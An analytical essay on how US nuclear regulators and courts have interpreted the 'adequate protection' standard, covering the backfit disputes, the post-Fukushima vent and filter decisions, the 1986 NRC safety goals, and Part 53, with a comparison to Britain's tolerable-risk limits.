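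This view overlooks that the "adequate protection" standard does not specify an acceptable yearly chance of disaster. Because Congress had not set one, the experts had to choose it as well as do the engineering.

### What the Act requires and what it permits

Section 182(a) of the Act requires the Commission to make sure that a plant will "provide adequate protection to the health and safety of the public". Section 161 permits the Commission to set whatever standards it considers "necessary or desirable" to protect health or "to minimize danger to life or property". Neither section mentions probability or cost.

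The Commission takes "adequate protection" to mean "no undue risk", and it presumes that a plant that complies with its rules meets the standard. New information, such as an unforeseen hazard, can overturn the presumption. According to the NRC's history of its safety goals, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards suggested in 1989 judging the rules as a whole by whether plants built under them met those numerical goals. The commissioners answered in 1990 that adequate protection was "a case by case finding" and needed no general definition.

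### How the courts read the standard

The first case to reach the Supreme Court concerned the fast breeder reactor near Detroit, which the AEC had let a company start building despite doubts among the AEC's own advisers. Three labour unions, fearing for their members' health and property, argued that the AEC had to establish the plant's safety before construction. They thought the AEC would be unlikely to refuse to let the plant run once the company had spent heavily on it. *Atomic Energy Law*, a note in the Michigan Law Review, records that an appeals court set the permit aside.

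The U.S. Supreme Court's *Power Reactor Development Co. v. Electricians* (1961) reversed that ruling. The justices held that Congress had intended a step-by-step procedure, in which the Commission could grant a construction permit if it had reasonable assurance that a reactor of that general type could run safely at that place. The definitive finding of adequate protection could wait until the company applied to operate the plant. The Commission also didn't need "compelling reasons" to allow a reactor near a large city. The company was building at its own risk, because the Commission could not consider its investment when deciding whether to let the plant operate. Justice Douglas, in dissent, called this a "lighthearted approach" to a deadly technology. The plant got its operating licence, and in October 1966 part of its fuel melted, without a serious release of radioactive material.

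In *Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power Corp. v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court went further and warned judges against second-guessing the Commission. The appeals court in Washington had sent back a Vermont plant's licence because it found the hearing behind the AEC's rule on nuclear waste inadequate. It had also sent back a Michigan plant's permit, partly because the advisory committee's report referred to "other problems" without explaining them in terms a layman could follow. The Supreme Court reversed both decisions without dissent. Justice Rehnquist wrote that Congress had "made a choice to at least try nuclear energy" and had given the courts a limited role in reviewing how the Commission carried it out, so anyone who thought the choice mistaken had to persuade Congress or the states.

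*Vermont Yankee* concerned procedure and environmental review, but its reasoning applies equally to safety. When the Court upheld a later version of the waste rule in 1983, Environmental Law Reporter (1983) described a "pattern of deference" to the NRC. It said the decision removed legal doubt about some 90 licences and permits and seemed to let agencies deal summarily with uncertain harms.

Lower courts meanwhile established that "adequate" does not mean free of risk. The appeals court in Washington held this in 1976, 1984 and 1991, without specifying how much risk the Act allows. In the 1991 case, opponents of the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire wanted to test its emergency plans against the radiation doses that particular accidents would cause. According to Environmental Law Reporter's summary, *Massachusetts v. NRC* (1991), the court let the NRC apply general planning standards instead,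 because Congress had given it "unusually broad authority" and the Act allows some risk.

### The fight over backfits

The sharpest disputes were about plants that already had licences. A change the regulator orders in such a plant is called a backfit. A pump that costs little to add during design can take months of shutdown to add to a finished plant.

The AEC's first backfit rule, from 1970, allowed it to order a change that provided "substantial, additional protection which is required for the public health and safety". The rule gave no method for deciding which changes qualified. By the end of the decade, Kemeny's commission on Three Mile Island had complained that the rule had not made the NRC consider systematically whether older plants needed improvement, and the industry had complained that the NRC imposed changes with little thought for their cost or value.

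The industry had some evidence. *Process for Backfitting Changes in Nuclear Plants Has Improved* (1985), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, cites an industry estimate that backfits cost up to $90 million at each of the 35 oldest plants. The auditors found that the NRC's staff had not analysed whether individual backfits would substantially improve safety. The staff raised questions during licensing, and companies usually installed what they thought the staff wanted because a delay would have cost more. Two companies spent about $100,000 per plant on instruments to measure a chemical that helps control the reaction, but the NRC later decided that the accidents the instruments were meant for posed no significant risk to the public. A revised test for backup diesel generators made the generators less reliable.

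In 1985 the NRC adopted a new rule under which a backfit had to increase protection substantially, and by enough to justify its cost. The staff were to weigh nine factors, including the change in risk to the public, the cost of downtime and the burden on the NRC. The test did not apply to changes needed to bring a plant into compliance with existing rules or to ensure that it posed no undue risk. But the NRC said in its explanation of the rule that this exception did not cover new interpretations of "no undue risk", which meant that cost could stop the agency from raising that standard.

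The Union of Concerned Scientists, which had cross-examined the AEC's witnesses on emergency cooling, sued the NRC. It argued that the Act barred the agency from considering cost in any backfit decision. The D.C. Circuit rejected that argument but ruled in the group's favor in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987).

Judge Abner Mikva, writing for the court, noted that Section 182(a) mentions only health and safety, and that Congress knew how to ask for cost-benefit analysis, since it had done so for flood control in 1936. The AEC had also ruled in 1973, in the Maine Yankee case, that a reactor is "no safer because it is needed". Mikva concluded that the NRC must determine what adequate protection requires, and enforce it, without regard to cost. He reasoned that Section 161 had to add something to that duty, so he read it as a power to require more than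 adequate protection. Because the NRC was free not to use this power, it could consider cost when deciding whether to use it. The court struck down the 1985 rule because it allowed the NRC to consider cost in defining adequate protection. Mikva called the rule "an exemplar of ambiguity and vagueness" and suspected that the NRC had made it vague on purpose.

Judge Stephen Williams agreed that the rule had to go back to the NRC but thought the court did not need to bar the agency from considering cost in decisions about adequate protection. He imagined an energy shortage so severe that doing without reactors would kill more people than an expensive precaution would save. A regulator that could not consider cost would still have to require the precaution. Williams also explained why the challengers' total ban on cost would not work. Some improvements are cheap to build into a new plant but very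 expensive to add to an old one. If the NRC could never consider cost, it would have to require such an improvement in every plant, which might force old ones to close, or not require it even in new ones.

The NRC issued a revised rule in June 1988. The agency kept the cost test but promised to ignore cost in "defining, redefining, or enforcing" adequate protection, and to always order any backfit needed for adequate protection. The Union of Concerned Scientists sued again, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the new rule in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1989).

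### Two tiers and the line between them

American law has had two tiers of reactor safety ever since. *Backfitting Guidelines* (Allison, Conran and Trottier, 1990), a handbook for the NRC's staff, explains how officials must justify a backfit. If the backfit enforces an existing rule or secures adequate protection, they document their reasons and do not consider cost. For any other backfit, they must show that it substantially increases safety and that the increase justifies the cost.

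Whether the NRC can order a measure therefore depends largely on which tier it belongs to. Suppose a modification costs $15 million per plant and averts harm that analysts value at $5 million. If adequate protection requires the modification, every plant must have it, and an owner who cannot pay must shut down. Otherwise, the NRC's own rule generally forbids the agency to order it.

In the 1989 case, the challengers argued that nothing in the rule stopped the NRC from still considering cost when it chose the tier for a change. An official who thought a change too expensive could classify it as going beyond adequate protection and record only an engineering judgement. The challengers asked for "objective criteria" to separate the two tiers. They also objected to the NRC's internal manual, which let plant owners appeal at each stage, including over the choice of tier, but gave the public no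 chance to comment.

The D.C. Circuit rejected these arguments. Congress had neither defined adequate protection nor told the NRC to define it, and the challengers conceded that its meaning had to change with technology. The NRC could therefore decide what it meant case by case. The court expected most disputes to be about whether a plant complied with existing rules, so nobody would need to determine exactly how much safety adequate protection required. Objectors could challenge any case in which the NRC misused its discretion.

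The court's assurance that anyone may petition the NRC to order a backfit is weaker than it seems. Judges have generally declined to review the NRC's refusals, on the ground that an agency may decide when to enforce its rules, so a neighbour who wants a backfit usually cannot go to court to get one. An owner ordered to spend $15 million on a backfit, by contrast, can challenge the order in court.

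### Sorting the lessons of Fukushima

After the accident at Fukushima Daiichi in March 2011, the NRC had to sort a long list of proposed measures into the two tiers. A staff task force reported that July that American plants posed no imminent risk. Its first recommendation was to replace a "patchwork" of requirements with a coherent account of what adequate protection included. The commissioners closed that recommendation in 2014 without adopting it.

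The commissioners issued three orders in March 2012. The first required every plant to prepare for a long loss of power, largely with portable pumps and generators. The second required reliable vents at 31 boiling-water reactors whose containments resembled those at Fukushima. These containments are fairly small, and steam from an overheating core can burst them unless operators let some of it out. The commissioners declared both measures necessary for adequate protection, although a year earlier the same plants had counted as adequately safe without them. Because of that declaration, nobody had to show that the measures were worth their cost.

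The third order required better water-level gauges in used-fuel pools. The commissioners called the gauges a significant improvement and exempted the order from the backfit rule, rather than declare the gauges necessary for adequate protection or put them through the cost test.

The longest argument was over filters for the vents. Venting steam to save the containment also releases radioactive material. A filter, often a tank of water through which the gas bubbles, catches most of it, and several European countries had installed them in the 1980s and 1990s. In November 2012 the NRC's staff compared a vent able to work after the core had melted, at about $2 million per reactor, with the same vent plus a filter, at about $15 million. They treated both as going beyond adequate protection, which meant that both had to pass the cost test. The filter failed the test on the benefits the staff could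 put in dollars, but they recommended it anyway because of benefits they could not put in dollars, such as an extra layer of defence if the calculations were wrong.

A rough calculation shows why a filter has trouble passing a cost-benefit test. If core damage occurs once in 50,000 reactor-years, close to what the staff assumed, a reactor with 25 years left to run has a 1 in 2,000 chance of such an accident. A $15 million filter is then worth its cost only if it would avert at least $30 billion of harm in that accident. If the true frequency is ten times higher, $3 billion is enough. The result depends on an accident frequency that nobody can measure directly and on the price analysts put on abandoned land.

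In March 2013 the commissioners ordered the stronger vent and sent the filter for further study. The staff then found that the risk to people living nearby was already far below the NRC's safety goals and that filters were not worth their cost. The commissioners dropped the idea in August 2015.

| Measure | Commissioners' decision | Part played by cost |
|---|---|---|
| Portable pumps and generators | Adequate protection, ordered in 2012 | None |
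| Reliable vents | Adequate protection, ordered in 2012 | None |
| Gauges in used-fuel pools | Exempt from the backfit rule, ordered in 2012 | No formal test |
| Vents that work after a core melts | Beyond adequate protection, ordered in 2013 | Passed at about $2 million per reactor |
| Filters on the vents | Beyond adequate protection, dropped in 2015 | Failed at about $15 million per reactor |

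The commissioners disagreed again about what adequate protection required in January 2019, when they turned the order on portable equipment into a permanent rule. By then, plant owners had recalculated the floods and earthquakes their sites might face, and many had found hazards greater than their plants were designed for. The staff's draft required the emergency equipment to withstand these hazards as part of adequate protection. The commissioners voted three to two to remove that requirement. The majority held that adequate protection did not demand it of every plant and that the NRC could deal with sites individually. The minority thought it made no sense to let plants prepare for outdated hazards. All five had the same engineering evidence, and they could not determine from the Act which side had read "adequate" correctly.

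### Whether Congress delegated too much

Defenders of the arrangement reply that Congress made this choice knowingly. A Senate report on the 1954 Act acknowledged that the technology posed "grave threats to the very existence of civilization". In 1974, while Congress was creating the NRC, an industry witness asked it to make regulators show that new safety requirements were worth their cost. Representative Chet Holifield answered that this would probably mean changing the Atomic Energy Act, and Congress did not change the standard.

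The defenders' better argument is that knowledge changes. The NRC wrote in 1988 that a general definition of adequate protection "does not exist, and cannot exist, at least not yet". Because the standard was open, the commissioners could tighten it within a year of Fukushima without waiting for a new law. If Congress had written a number into the Act in 1954, the number would have rested on almost no operating experience and might have been very hard to change.

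The objection is that no elected body has ever said how much risk is acceptable. Congress cannot have approved a level in 1954, when nobody could calculate one, and its silence since then is weak evidence that it approves of the level the NRC has chosen. The courts do not set a level either. Under *Vermont Yankee*, a person who thinks the risk is too high must take the matter to Congress, but the Act that Congress wrote leaves it to the NRC, which may decide it case by case under the 1989 ruling.

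Licensing hearings offered little more. *Unresolved Safety Issues in Nuclear Power Plant Licensing*, a 1980 note in the Columbia Journal of Environmental Law, explains that objectors normally could not dispute the regulations themselves. If a safety problem affected many plants, NRC staff could label it "generic" and deal with it outside the hearing while construction continued. The NRC classed only 17 of more than 100 such problems as unresolved safety issues.

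The need to keep up with new knowledge justifies letting experts revise the requirements for pumps and vents, but it does not explain why Congress could not set a safety target and review it every decade or so. The 1987 ruling makes the lack of a target more obvious, since it rules out cost as a basis for adequate protection but does not require zero risk. On how much risk is acceptable, Mikva quoted the Supreme Court's remark that few people consider driving a car or breathing city air unsafe. Congress had not written that comparison with everyday dangers into the Act.

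### After the end of *Chevron*

Under the 1984 *Chevron* decision, federal courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended this practice in June 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, and judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means.

*Loper Bright* may have little effect on adequate protection. The D.C. Circuit did not rely on *Chevron* in 1987, because it found the Act clear enough to reach the same result with or without deference. *Loper Bright* also left room for Congress to give agencies discretion through flexible words. Chief Justice Roberts mentioned "appropriate" and "reasonable", and "adequate" looks like another such word. A court would still check that the NRC had stayed within the Act and given sensible reasons, but it would probably not choose a level of safety itself.

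Disputes about what the Act covers are more likely to come out differently. In December 2024 Texas, Utah and Last Energy, a company that designs small reactors, sued the NRC, arguing that under the Act's definitions some reactors are too small and safe to need an NRC licence. The NRC can no longer ask a court to defer to its reading of the Act on such questions.

Courts would also not defer to the NRC if it reinterpreted section 182(a) to allow it to consider cost. Executive Order 14300 directs the agency to consider the economic benefits of nuclear power, but the order cannot amend the statute. However, the 1987 ruling restricts only the reasons the NRC may give. If the commissioners decided on engineering grounds that less protection was adequate, a challenger would have to persuade a court that their technical judgement was unreasonable.

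## How the 1986 safety goals were chosen

The NRC has never defined adequate protection, but in August 1986 it published a policy statement, the safety goals, on how small the risk from reactors should be. The statement followed seven years of work by the commissioners, their staff and their advisers. It contains two numerical tests, the quantitative health objectives, each of which limits a plant's risk to its neighbours to 0.1 percent of a risk they already face.

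Officials had suggested figures before. According to the NRC's history of the goals, the AEC's regulatory staff proposed in 1973 that accidents exposing people off the site to more than 25 rem should happen less than once in a million reactor-years. Three years later the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, answering questions from Congress, suggested the same frequency for an accident as deadly as the crash of a mid-sized airliner. The use of the same frequency for a far worse accident suggests that one in a million was a convenient round figure rather than the result of a calculation.

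The accident at Three Mile Island made the matter urgent. In May 1979 the advisory committee recommended that the NRC consider setting numerical goals. The Kemeny and Rogovin inquiries both told the agency to explain what level of safety it was trying to reach. The commissioners agreed to write a policy and invited the committee to develop its idea.

### The advisory committee's proposal of 1980

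The committee, a panel of scientists and engineers whom the commissioners appoint, delivered a trial proposal for safety criteria in October 1980. It called setting such criteria a predominantly social and political task. For most criteria, it proposed both a limit and a lower goal. The criteria covered dangerous conditions inside the reactor, the risk to the most exposed individual, and the total number of deaths.

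For the total, the committee compared nuclear power with coal. It estimated that pollution from a coal-fired plant kills between 10 and 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours generated, a little more than a large reactor can produce in a year. It therefore set the upper limit for delayed cancer deaths from a nuclear plant at 10 for the same amount of electricity, the low end of the range for coal, and set the goal at fewer than two. Its limits for deaths soon after an accident were five times stricter.

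The committee also gave extra weight to large accidents by raising the number of early deaths in each accident to the power 1.2, so 1,000 early deaths in a single accident counted as about 4,000. Once a plant met the other criteria, the committee wanted its owner to keep reducing risk under a version of ALARA that required spending up to $1 million for each delayed cancer death averted and $5 million for each early death. Preventing 1,000 accidents that each killed one person early would justify spending $5 billion, while preventing one accident that killed 1,000 would justify about $20 billion. For property damage, owners would spend up to twice the loss they expected to avert, partly because some losses are hard to price and partly because the committee preferred preventing damage to repairing it.

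The committee considered a limit on the loss of shared resources, such as an aquifer or good farmland, but proposed none because it had no sound basis for a number.

### The industry's alternatives

Three bodies on the industry's side offered their own schemes. The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade association, proposed in 1981 that a plant should expose no neighbour to a yearly risk of death above 1 in 100,000, and that accidents should kill on average no more than 0.1 people a year for each 1,000 megawatts of capacity. It agreed with the committee on a limit of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year for serious core damage, a figure it had derived from the goal that accidents as serious as Three Mile Island should happen about once in several decades across the whole country. It would have used cost-benefit analysis only for backfits, with a ceiling of $100 per person-rem, which it equated to $1 million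 per life.

Chauncey Starr of the Electric Power Research Institute, the utilities' research body, thought reactor owners had a stronger motive to prevent accidents than any regulator could give them, because damage to a reactor would ruin their investment. On this view, the NRC needed to set design standards only for features that protect the public but not the plant, chiefly containment and remote sites. Otherwise, it needed to check that companies were protecting their investments. Starr put the upper limit on risk at the level of the everyday dangers people normally accept, about 1 death a year per 10,000 people.

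The third scheme came from General Atomic, a reactor manufacturer, which drew lines of the kind Farmer had proposed in 1967, including two for societal risk. For an accident with a frequency of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, a "balanced" policy would permit 100 later cancer deaths, while an "emphasized" policy, which gave more weight to nuclear risk, would permit 0.1. Engineers could draw either line, so choosing between limits that differed by a factor of 1,000 was a policy decision.

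### Two workshops

The NRC took these ideas to two workshops of invited guests from industry, universities, public interest groups and elsewhere. The first met in Palo Alto, California, in April 1981. The NRC's *Workshop on Frameworks for Developing a Safety Goal* (1981) records the panels' conclusions.

The panel on numerical goals, led by the physicist Herbert Kouts, found the rival proposals surprisingly close, given that the criteria behind each were "largely arbitrary". Its members took this agreement as a sign that much of the work was done. It is weaker evidence of that than it seems, because the people who wrote the proposals had read the same risk studies and knew roughly what existing plants could achieve.

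All but one member of the panel rejected ALARA ("as low as reasonably achievable"). They argued that no university could survive if it withheld degrees from students who had met every requirement on the grounds that they could do better with a little more effort. The comparison assumes that a plant that meets its safety goal has done everything the public can fairly ask, but the dispute over ALARA is about whether plants should have to do more.

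Kouts's panel could not agree on how to justify a number. Some members wanted nuclear power to be no riskier than other ways of making electricity, and others wanted its risk to be a small fraction of all man-made risk. Still others preferred to compare the risk with the benefits, or to set it low enough for general consent. The panel expected that someone in authority would have to decide and that the decision would then face a "political test". But it did not think the NRC should seek popularity, and wrote that there would be more "charming quacks" if the public licensed doctors by open hearing.

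A second panel, under the economist Lester Lave, was more concerned about process. It said the NRC had to identify and involve everyone with a stake in the outcome, however cumbersome that was, and that deaths and illness alone were too narrow a basis for a decision. It also warned that an accident probability such as 1 in 10 million is at the edge of what anyone can know. It called the advisory committee's draft an exemplary beginning but said the NRC could not accept it as written.

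The second workshop, at Harpers Ferry, West Virginia, in July 1981, examined a draft statement by the NRC's staff and the main alternatives to it.

### From the 1982 draft to the 1986 statement

In February 1982 the commissioners published a draft for public comment. They dropped the committee's paired limits, its ceiling on total deaths and its extra weight for large accidents, and proposed two qualitative goals and two numerical tests, each of which set a cap at 0.1 percent of an existing risk. They kept ALARA, a limit on core melts and a price of $1,000 per person-rem, ten times the Atomic Industrial Forum's figure.

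The NRC held four public meetings on the draft that year, and the commissioners then revised it themselves. The NRC's *Revised Safety Goal Policy Statement* (1983) is a marked-up copy sent to the five commissioners (Palladino, Gilinsky, Ahearne, Roberts and Asselstine) after a meeting on 5 January, with the transcript page noted beside each change. In it, the commissioners insisted that no death from a nuclear plant would ever be "acceptable" and that they were discussing "acceptable risks, not acceptable deaths". They published the revised policy in March for a two-year trial, during which nobody could use it in licensing or argue over it in NRC hearings.

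| Element | 1982 draft | 1983 trial policy | 1986 statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALARA | Part of the goal for society | Dropped | Absent |
| Limit on core melts, 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year | Included | Included, but ranked below the health tests | Dropped |
| $1,000 per person-rem | For improvements beyond the numerical tests | Mainly for plants that miss a test | Dropped |
| Area for the cancer test | 50 miles | 50 miles | 10 miles |
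| Large release, 1 in 1,000,000 per reactor-year | Absent | Absent | Proposed for further study |

Dropping ALARA made the goals a point at which the search for safety improvements could stop. Under the 1982 draft, a plant that met the numerical tests would still have had to look for improvements worth their cost, but under the trial policy the staff were to do no further cost-benefit analysis once a plant had met all the goals.

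During the trial, the staff compared a few past decisions with the goals and found the decisions broadly consistent with them, although the result depended on how the staff applied the goals and treated uncertainty. The advisory committee worried that cost-benefit analysis would dominate safety decisions. It also supported the staff's suggestion to shrink the area used for the cancer test.

The commissioners reached agreement in late June 1986, two months after Chernobyl and days before Palladino retired as chairman. His successor, Lando Zech, signed the statement. The commissioners had replaced the numerical limit on core melts with the aim of reasonable assurance that no American plant would have a severe core damage accident. This aim is more ambitious than the number, but no one can test a plant against it, and it is hard to reconcile with any accident frequency above zero.

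### What the goals require

The goal for individuals is that people should have enough protection from the consequences of plant operation to "bear no significant additional risk to life and health". The goal for society is that the risks to life and health from nuclear plants should be "comparable to or less than" those of making electricity by "viable competing technologies" and "should not be a significant addition to other societal ...".

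The quantitative health objectives measure whether plants achieve this:

- **Prompt death.** For an average individual in the vicinity of a plant, the risk of prompt death from reactor accidents should not exceed 0.1 percent of the summed risk of prompt death from other accidents "to which members of the U.S. population are generally exposed".
- **Cancer.** For the population in the area near a plant, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation should not exceed 0.1 percent of the summed risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

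In the 1980s, about 5 in 10,000 Americans died in accidents each year, mostly in road crashes and falls. A thousandth of that is 5 in 10 million, or 1 in 2 million. About 2 in 1,000 died of cancer each year, and a thousandth of that is 2 in a million, or 1 in 500,000. If 100,000 people live near a plant, about 200 of them die each year of cancer from other causes. Under the goal, the plant may add an average of one cancer death every five years.

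For prompt death, the commissioners defined the vicinity as the area within one mile of the site boundary, because the calculated risk of fatal radiation sickness was greatest there. If nobody lives that close, the analyst assumes that one person lives a mile away. For cancer, the vicinity is the area within ten miles, where the commissioners expected most significant exposures. The 50-mile circle in the earlier drafts covers 25 times that area, so it would have averaged the risk to close neighbours with the risk to many people who would receive much less radiation.

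Both tests use averages. The commissioners explained in the 1983 draft that the analyst adds up the risks of everyone living within a mile and divides by the number of residents. A family directly downwind at the fence can therefore face a risk above the objective, as long as others face less.

The commissioners gave little argument for choosing 0.1 percent. They judged it low enough that people near a plant would have no special reason for concern, and added that a somewhat higher risk would not necessarily be significant. Their reasoning would support 0.05 or 0.2 percent equally well. It also depends on an assumption many critics reject, that an imposed risk is acceptable because people already live with larger ones.

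### Core damage and large releases

The health objectives are awkward for engineers to use because testing a plant against them requires modelling the weather, the evacuation and the effects of radiation on people. The NRC therefore looked for simpler figures that, if met, would imply that the plant also met the health objectives.

In June 1990 the commissioners brought back the figure they had dropped in 1986, calling a core damage frequency below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year a "very useful subsidiary benchmark". The United States had a little over 100 reactors at the time. If each had exactly met the benchmark, the country could have expected about one damaged core a century, with about an 18 percent chance of at least one in any 20 years. In 1985 the NRC had told a congressional committee that the chance over the next 20 years might be as high as 45 percent, assuming a frequency three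 times the later benchmark.

In 1986 the commissioners suggested a guideline of less than one large release in a million reactor-years, but they didn't define "large". The staff spent several years on a definition and concluded in 1993 that any they could devise would make the guideline several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives. With the advisory committee's support, the commissioners let the staff stop working on it.

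The NRC later settled on large early release frequency, which counts only large releases that escape before people nearby can leave. Its staff's 1997 guideline was 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year. At that frequency, the average yearly risk of death for neighbours within a mile does not exceed the health objective of 1 in 2 million, as long as a release kills no more than one in 20 of them.

By 1990 the utilities' research institute and General Electric were aiming for a core damage frequency of 1 in 100,000 in new designs, a tenth of the benchmark. The commissioners praised the target but refused to make it a requirement.

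### What the goals leave out

The commissioners left sabotage and the theft of nuclear material out of the goals because they had no way to measure the risk. They also left out the mining, processing and disposal of fuel, which they had separately judged to pose little danger.

The goals' omission of land contamination matters more. An accident can force a large population from its homes without killing anyone promptly, and such an accident would barely count against the health objectives. Fukushima was close to such a case. Radiation caused no prompt deaths, but well over 100,000 people left the area. The NRC's staff had raised the problem in 1997, citing Chernobyl. In 2000 they suggested adding a statement to the policy that there be no adverse impact on the environment. They did not suggest a numerical goal because they thought the available models were too weak. The commissioners rejected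 the proposed statement. After Fukushima, most members of the advisory committee wanted to explore changes to the framework, but in March 2013 the commissioners chose only to update the guidance on cost-benefit analysis. They wrote that economic consequences were not equivalent "in regulatory character" to adequate protection.

The numbers also do not limit total deaths. The advisory committee noticed in 1985 that the cancer objective, though meant to protect society, measures individual risk, because the result does not depend on how many people are exposed. A reactor beside a city of two million that gave each inhabitant a yearly risk of 1 in 100 million would be 200 times below the limit, even if its worst accident killed thousands.

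Frederick Bernthal, one of the commissioners in 1986, made this complaint in separate views attached to the statement. He did not oppose the statement but thought it left too much out, and he pointed out that a reactor in New York's Central Park could meet the numerical objectives. He wanted a further limit on the risk to the whole American population. He also wanted goals that ordinary people could understand: no more than one severe core damage accident in the country per century, and no more than one with substantial off-site damage per thousand years.

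James Asselstine also approved the statement but wanted it to go further. He proposed that the containment should fail in fewer than 1 in 100 severe core damage accidents. Together with a core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000, that would have met the one-in-a-million figure for large releases that the NRC later abandoned. He would have defined a large release as one that gave a person at the site boundary a dose of 5 rem, roughly the level at which authorities would consider evacuation. He also wanted a stricter goal for the next generation of reactors.

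Asselstine's most serious charge was that the commissioners, in choosing the goals, had taken into account how safe most existing plants already seemed to be. The NRC's later findings are consistent with this. In 1990 the commissioners reported that the plants in a sample of risk assessments did better than the health objectives required. This may mean that the plants were very safe or that the objectives were easy to meet. The commissioners left open whether the NRC's regulations were stricter than necessary.

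### A goal that restrains the regulator

The safety goals are a policy statement, which binds nobody outside the agency. The commissioners wrote in 1986 that the goals did not replace the regulations and could not be the only basis for a licensing decision. In 1990 they added that uncertainties in risk assessment were still too large for numerical objectives to serve as licensing standards. They also refused to link the goals to adequate protection, which they continued to decide case by case, and told the staff to use the goals only to judge regulations in general. A plant may therefore be lawful without meeting both health objectives, and meeting them does not excuse it from the regulations.

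The goals do influence decisions about backfits. A backfit that goes beyond adequate protection must increase safety substantially, and since 1995 the staff have normally used the safety goals to judge whether it does. A change that lowers core damage frequency by at least 1 in 10,000 clearly qualifies. A plant that already meets the benchmark cannot achieve a reduction that large, so the staff have to argue for further backfits there on other grounds, such as a containment likely to fail early.

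In *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* (2001), Travers, then head of the NRC's staff, drafted a revision that called the safety goals "not limits, but goals" and described them as guidance on "how far to go" in proposing improvements. The commissioners had asked for the first phrase but declined to issue the revision, and the 1986 text stayed in force.

The arrangement favours plant owners, who break no rule if their plants miss the goals and can argue against further requirements if their plants meet them. After Fukushima, the staff's finding that the risk was far below the goals helped to defeat a proposal to require filtered vents. Yet the commissioners had been unwilling to refuse a licence because of a calculated risk, since the calculations were so uncertain. They are just as uncertain when used to argue against a backfit. The defence is that the staff may also rely on qualitative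 arguments, and that without some stopping point they could demand improvements indefinitely, as the industry had complained before 1985.

### Who authorised the goals

Five appointed commissioners agreed on the safety goals in June 1986, but Palladino retired before the goals were signed, leaving four. The Commission had consulted widely by the standards of the time, holding two workshops and several public meetings, publishing a draft, and running a trial period. Anyone could comment, but only the commissioners could vote, and the NRC chose whom to invite to the workshops.

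Congress did not vote on the goals. It could have overruled them at any time, and some would count its silence as consent, but legislators had little reason to take up a statement that changed no plant's licence. So the political test that Kouts's panel expected never clearly took place. In 2019, Congress told the NRC to write a new, partly risk-based framework for advanced reactors, and again let the agency decide how much risk was acceptable.

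### Part 53 and the proposals of 2026

That framework, Part 53, appeared in the Federal Register on 30 March 2026. Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors* traces it partly to the 2019 law and partly to a method that the industry developed with support from the Department of Energy. That method, which the NRC's staff endorsed in 2020, includes both health objectives and words them firmly. The average risk of prompt death within a mile "shall not exceed" 5 in 10 million a year, and the average risk of fatal cancer within ten miles must not exceed 2 in a million a year. In the same year, the commissioners described their safety-goal policy as "an acceptable minimum safety standard for new reactors", which is closer to a limit than anything the commission had said in 1986 or 1990.

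Part 53 itself is more flexible. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) explains that, for events other than design-basis accidents, applicants must demonstrate an appropriate level of safety using "comprehensive risk metrics". Applicants propose both the metrics and their targets, according to Mondaq's *Navigating nuclear: what Part 53 previews for future rulemakings*. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* reports that NRC officials said they had changed a proposal on health objectives before issuing the final rule. In 2026 the agency also asked for comments on a draft guide, *Comprehensive Risk Metrics and Associated Risk Performance Objectives for Commercial Nuclear Plants*, which describes approaches its staff would accept.

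Part 53 therefore neither requires every applicant to use the two objectives nor abolishes them. The applicant proposes how small the risk should be, and the NRC decides whether to accept that. An applicant can presumably still propose the two objectives, since the industry's method already contains them. For reactors under the older rules, the goals keep the status they have had since 1986. The 553-page licensing overhaul of July 2026 could change that once it is final, but in early December it was still a proposal.

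## Britain's limits of tolerable risk

The American safety goals bind nobody outside the NRC, so a plant may lawfully miss them. In Britain, regulators published limits that no new plant may exceed, and the law requires operators to reduce risk below those limits where they reasonably can. The case for this approach is that any figure for tolerable risk rests partly on a value judgement, so the regulator should publish the figure, explain it and listen to people who disagree. The duty to reduce risk further also gives some protection if the figure is too lenient.

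### A duty from the coal mines

The duty is older than nuclear power. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal considered the case of a miner killed when an underground roadway collapsed. The law required mine owners to keep roadways secure unless this was not reasonably practicable, and the Board argued that shoring up every roadway would cost too much. Lord Justice Asquith held that an owner escapes liability only by showing "a gross disproportion" between the sacrifice and the risk, a rule that became the ALARP test. The Board had not shown this for the roadway that collapsed, so the miner's widow won.

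Parliament used the phrase "reasonably practicable" again in the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which covers nearly every workplace. HSE's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear plants* (1992) explains that section 2 of the Act protects employees and section 3 protects everyone else the work may affect, including a reactor's neighbours. Under section 40, an employer facing prosecution must prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

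The word "gross" is not in the Act, and judges have disagreed about whether the test requires it. In some early cases, judges asked only whether a precaution was disproportionate to the risk. In a 2011 Supreme Court case about factory workers' hearing, Lord Mance called gross disproportion "an unjustified gloss on the statutory wording". *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025) reports that lawyers disagree about whether that remark binds other courts.

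### Tolerable and acceptable

HSE published *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* in February 1988, on the recommendation of the inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor, and revised it in 1992. The paper distinguishes tolerating a risk from accepting it. Accepting a risk means taking it pretty well as it is, while tolerating it means living with it for the sake of some benefit, keeping it under review and reducing it further where possible.

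The document divides risks into three bands. A risk in the top band is intolerable, and no ordinary benefit can justify it. An operator may run a risk in the middle band only if it is as low as reasonably practicable. In the bottom band, which HSE called broadly acceptable, the regulator does not ask for further improvements as long as the precautions stay in place. The table gives the figures that divide the bands, and a stricter benchmark for new reactors.

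| Yearly risk of death | What it marks | Comparison HSE gave |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Most that any large group of workers should bear | The riskier groups in mining, construction and offshore oil |
| 1 in 10,000 | Most that any member of the public should bear from one large plant | Dying in a traffic accident |
| 1 in 100,000 | Benchmark for new nuclear stations | None; HSE judged it achievable |
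| 1 in 1,000,000 | Top of the broadly acceptable band | Electrocution at home |

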